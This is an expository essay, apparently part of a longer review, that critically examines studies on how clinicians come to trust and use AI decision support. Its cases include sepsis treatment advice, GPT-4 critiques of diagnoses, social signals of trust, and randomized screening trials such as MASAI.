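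*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach for clinical software, based on a study of 272 participants. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but showing its accuracy on similar past cases did. The participants were apparently not clinicians. The design, the number of participants and four of the five authors match an earlier paper, *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), which recruited American adults online. Those participants used facts such as age, education and working hours to guess whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year.

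After ten practice cases, each participant judged 40 people and learned after every answer whether it was right. Four of the five groups had help from an AI system that was right 80% of the time.

| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| AI's answer and its overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| AI's answer and its confidence in that answer | 82.5% |
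| AI's answer, its overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI, by between one and two answers in 40. But the gap between the group that saw only the overall accuracy and the group that also saw the figure for similar people was about two points, which could easily be due to chance. The study therefore doesn't establish that adding the specific figure works better than giving the overall accuracy alone. It also doesn't show that the specific figure has any advantage over a plain confidence score, which is usually easier to produce.

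Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's eight errors so that both displays warned users in four cases and falsely reassured them in the other four. Compared with people who saw only the AI's answer, people with either display followed fewer of the flagged errors but more of the unflagged ones. Gurney and colleagues write that the figure for similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. In the earlier paper, people who saw that figure followed such errors slightly less often than people who saw confidence scores, but the difference was not significant.

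Participants made better decisions but didn't report understanding the system any better. Gurney and colleagues take this as a sign that calibration comes from exposure rather than explanation. But every group had the same practice and feedback, so the study can't show what exposure contributed.

Doctors might gain more from such figures than people guessing incomes do, since a wrong decision does more harm and the model's accuracy may vary more between patients. But the figures' reliability depends on how large the patient groups are and how similar the patients in them are. If a model was right about 16 of 20 similar patients, its true accuracy for that group could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. With 160 right out of 200, the range narrows to about 74% to 85%, but a group that large may include patients who are not very similar.

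The software also has to identify similar patients using only the information it has. CORONET's inputs did not include cancer emergencies, so a figure based on patients with inputs like Daniel's would have grouped him with patients who could safely go home.

### Poor advice as a reason to think again

Advice that a doctor doesn't accept can still help if it leads the doctor to notice something or reconsider a plan. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect among 228 American critical care physicians. Their model finds the 100 most similar moments in earlier patients' records, groups them by treatment, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. In the records of 6,928 other patients, its recommendations appeared better overall than the original doctors' decisions.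 The advantage was significantly smaller, and may have reversed, for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and for those whose plausible treatments differed widely.

The experiment used six complex cases. Each physician treated four to six of them, with AI advice on all but one, and chose among 14 to 16 plans that combined fluids or diuretics with vasopressors. Five specialists had already scored every plan without seeing the AI's advice, and the researchers counted the top-scoring plans as optimal. Each physician saw advice in only one format.

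| Format of the advice | Physicians chose an optimal plan | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The paper's abstract compares the 56.3% with a simulated figure, 31.8%. That is weak evidence that the advice helped, because physicians without AI reached 47.1%, so physicians who ignored the advice would also have beaten 31.8%. Comparing 56.3% with 47.1% is more useful, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The single recommendation did lead to significantly better decisions than the list of options to avoid. So the format matters, and the experiment provides some evidence that even advice that is usually not the best can improve decisions.

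Sivaraman and colleagues think physicians reconsidered the case when the advice surprised them and moved part of the way towards it. For example, a physician who planned to give only a vasopressor might see a recommendation to give only fluid, and decide to give both. When the single recommendation was poor, physicians chose a plan one step away from it in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% without AI. When it was good, that share fell from 48.7% without AI to 21.3% with it. The researchers conclude that physicians adapted the advice according to its quality.

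Physicians could produce much of the same pattern by moving one step towards every recommendation, good or bad. When the advice was good, almost half of the physicians without AI were already one step from the recommended plan, so moving one step would take them to it. When the advice was poor, most started further away, and one step would often leave them one step short of it. Physicians also chose the exact recommended plan more often with AI than without it (26.8% compared with 8.0%), and this increase was not clearly smaller when the plan was poor.

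Moving closer to the advice helped because, in the cases with poor advice, plans next to the recommended one were optimal far more often than plans further away. There were only six cases, so this pattern may be due to which ones happened to be selected. If the best plan had been at the opposite end of the range, moving towards the advice would have made the decision worse.

Direct evidence of rethinking is limited. Of the 158 physicians who left comments, seven wrote that the advice made them think harder or reassess the patient, and five of those had seen the single recommendation. One felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". The other formats seem to have taken attention away from the patient. Some physicians found it frustrating to see opposing options with similar confidence. When the AI wrongly listed good treatments as options to avoid, physicians chose them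 in 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% without AI.

The experiment grew out of a framework that the same group presented in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026). The framework treats each item on the screen as a separate cue that can affect the clinician's thinking, such as an unusual test result, a risk score, the treatment that other doctors gave similar patients, or a recommended plan. Most research instead assumes that clinicians accept or reject a recommendation and that explanations are there to help them choose. The group observed six intensive care teams and asked 25 physicians to think aloud about complex sepsis cases. Cues prompted the physicians to consider alternatives, resolve contradictory findings or settle on a plan.

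This framework is useful for thinking about the lists of factors that failed to change doctors' sepsis doses. An odd factor might not justify a dose but still prompt a doctor to check a result they had overlooked. But the framework describes how information enters a doctor's reasoning, and a cue that does so can also mislead the doctor. Earlier work, including the think-aloud study, had also led the group to expect that less prescriptive advice would better preserve independent reasoning, but physicians in the larger experiment did best with the plainest recommendation.

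### AI that comments on the doctor's reasoning

A system can also respond to the physician's argument. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) instructed a version of GPT-4 to compare its analysis of a case with the physician's. The system produced a table of possible diagnoses, showing whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed each one and the evidence for and against it. The physician could then discuss the case with the system.

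The trial randomized 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, to two groups. In one, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 gave their analysis first, using conventional resources such as reference websites. Both groups then saw the comparison. The researchers scored the diagnoses, the evidence for them and the proposed next steps, so a score of 85% does not mean 85% of diagnoses were right.

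| Who gave the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians with the system did significantly better than those without it, and the two versions did not differ significantly overall. The 75% figure seems to come from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the AI's analysis, so part of their seven-point gain may reflect a second look at the case. A second look doesn't explain the ten-point advantage of the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first, because they were a separate group.

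It is less clear that the comparison and the critique produced the gain. No group received the AI's answer without them, and neither group outperformed the AI alone. Everett and colleagues credit the new design because their earlier trial, which used the same cases and scoring, found no significant benefit from an ordinary chatbot. That is plausible, since the new system always gave physicians an analysis, while physicians in the earlier trial had to work out what to ask. But the two trials recruited different physicians at different times, so comparing them provides weaker evidence than a randomized comparison would.

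After physicians received the AI's analysis as a second opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. A physician who relies on the AI's critique has to recognise when one of its objections is wrong.

The system was also prone to anchoring, the tendency for an answer to stay close to information that came before it. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the program with the case, and the AI was then supposed to analyze the case independently. Its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of 29 of these cases, compared with 3% of 29 matching cases where the AI had gone first.

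This undermines the main advantage of a second opinion, because agreement between the model and the doctor is much weaker evidence if the model drew on the doctor's list. Yet nearly all the physicians in the trial said that seeing the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their own diagnoses. Developers could prevent the model from drawing on the doctor's list by having it finish its own analysis before it receives the doctor's.

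A critique has an advantage over an explanation of the model because a doctor can judge it without knowing whether it accurately describes the calculations that produced it. If the critique is that a fever does not fit a diagnosis of migraine, the doctor can check this against the patient and medical knowledge.

### Familiar screens and trusted colleagues

Clinicians are also influenced by the people and institutions around them. Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate 16 fictional scenarios. The scenarios varied in three signals about results, such as the AI's stated accuracy, and five about how clinicians used the system, such as whether their team agreed with it. The coefficients below show how strongly four of the signals affected trust.

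| Signal | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Familiar interface | 0.71 |
| Team consensus | 0.64 |
| Explainability | 0.63 |
| Stated accuracy | 0.10 |

Ríos-Díaz calculates that the five signals about use accounted for 80.3% of the total effect and the three about results for 19.7%. This is partly because there were more signals about use, which would account for 62.5% of the total if all eight signals had the same effect. On average, a signal about use had roughly two and a half times the effect of one about results. Each signal's effect also depends on which versions of it participants compare. For example, a rise in accuracy from 90% to 92% would be a much smaller change than the difference between a team that agrees and a team that does not.

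Clinicians put much more weight on accuracy in interviews and questionnaires. Health professionals in *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care* described accuracy and reliability as core prerequisites for trust. Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, in *Towards HCXAI*, found that professionals ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability. The results may be compatible, because clinicians can believe that accuracy matters most and still give little weight to a percentage from an unknown source, while treating their colleagues' agreement as a sign that somebody has checked.

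Whether trust raised in these ways would be well calibrated depends on whether the signal is more common with good systems than with bad ones. A familiar interface does not distinguish good systems from bad ones, since a hospital can put an unreliable model behind a familiar screen. The appearance of an explanation can also fail to distinguish them, as the Vienna experiment with random factors showed.

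Team consensus can be evidence that an AI system is good, but only if colleagues formed their opinions separately. In a made-up example, colleagues endorse 80% of good systems and 40% of bad ones, and a doctor starts with a 50% belief that a system is good. One endorsement should raise that to 67%, and three independent endorsements should raise it to 89%. If two of the three colleagues were only repeating the third's opinion, the doctor should stay at 67%.

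Institutional support is most informative when the institution has tested the system on its own patients. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 22 interviewees said their trust depended on local validation, perceived accuracy, the institution's endorsement and clear accountability. Clear accountability may make a doctor more willing to use the advice by settling who answers for a mistake, but it doesn't make the advice more likely to be right.

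### Evidence from patients' outcomes

The most direct reason to use a system is that patients do better when clinicians have it. Comparing patients whose doctors accepted the advice with patients whose doctors rejected it is a poor way to test this. In the think-aloud sepsis study, some clinicians followed the AI more readily when the patient seemed stable, and that habit can make advice look helpful even when it has no effect. In a made-up example, stable patients have a 5% risk of death and unstable patients a 30% risk, whatever the doctor decides. If doctors accept the advice more often for stable patients, the death rate will be lower among patients whose doctors accepted it.

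| | Stable patients | Unstable patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor accepted the advice | 80 | 20 | 10 of 100 |
| Doctor rejected the advice | 20 | 80 | 25 of 100 |

Adams and colleagues made such a comparison in 2022 for TREWS, a sepsis warning system in five American hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjusting for how ill the patients were. But clinicians may confirm alerts faster on well-staffed wards, where patients would do better anyway. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues say sepsis detection tools have had a modest effect on outcomes overall, largely because the tools do not consistently change what clinicians do.

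Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding at random who gets the system. In the Swedish MASAI trial, they assigned more than 105,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. In results from 2025, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. In 2026, researchers reported no increase in cancers diagnosed between screenings, with 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. A radiologist in a similar programme has a good reason to use the system even if nobody can explain how it scores an X-ray. But the trial tested AI-supported screening as a whole, so the radiologist can't learn from it when to overrule the AI about a particular woman.

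A tool can reduce clinicians' errors without measurably benefiting patients. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom and colleagues (2025) studied a language-model tool that warned clinicians about possible mistakes, using data from 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Independent physicians who reviewed visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study did not find a significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. The clinics also had to actively encourage clinicians to use the tool, so a clinic that only installed the software might see less benefit.

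A hospital could also show its doctors how their own past disagreements with a system turned out, but one doctor's record builds up slowly. In the earlier yes-or-no example, a doctor would disagree with the model on 29 of 100 scans, and the model would be right on 17 of those. From that record alone, the model's true success rate in disagreements could be anywhere from about 39% to 76%. Pooling many doctors' records would give a more precise figure but would hide differences between the doctors.

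The record can also be one-sided. If a dermatologist overrules the AI and decides not to biopsy a mole, nobody may learn which of them was right. Hospitals would need to follow up at least some of these patients to keep the record fair.

### What each approach needs from the clinician

| Approach | What the clinician has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on similar patients | Weigh a percentage against their own confidence | The group is too small, or differs from the patient in something the model does not record |
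| Advice as a prompt | Form a plan and be willing to revise it | The clinician moves towards poor advice without rethinking |
| Comparison and critique | Set out their reasoning and judge the objections | The AI repeats the clinician's ideas, or a wrong objection persuades |
| Team and institutional support | Find out whether colleagues have tested the system | Colleagues have copied one another, or only the screen is familiar |
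| Outcome evidence | Check that the trial's patients and use of the system match their own | An average benefit hides patients whom the advice harms, or the software has changed since the trial |

Prompts and critiques require the most effort from clinicians at the bedside. They work best for a clinician who knows the subject and has time to think, and are riskier for a junior doctor at night. The hospital or the developer does most of the work for accuracy figures and outcome trials in advance, so these are better suited to urgent decisions and less experienced staff.

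They also require different evidence. A hospital can measure how often a model is right about moles, but not about sepsis doses, because no one knows the right dose. A randomized trial could still show whether more patients survive when their doctors have the advice.
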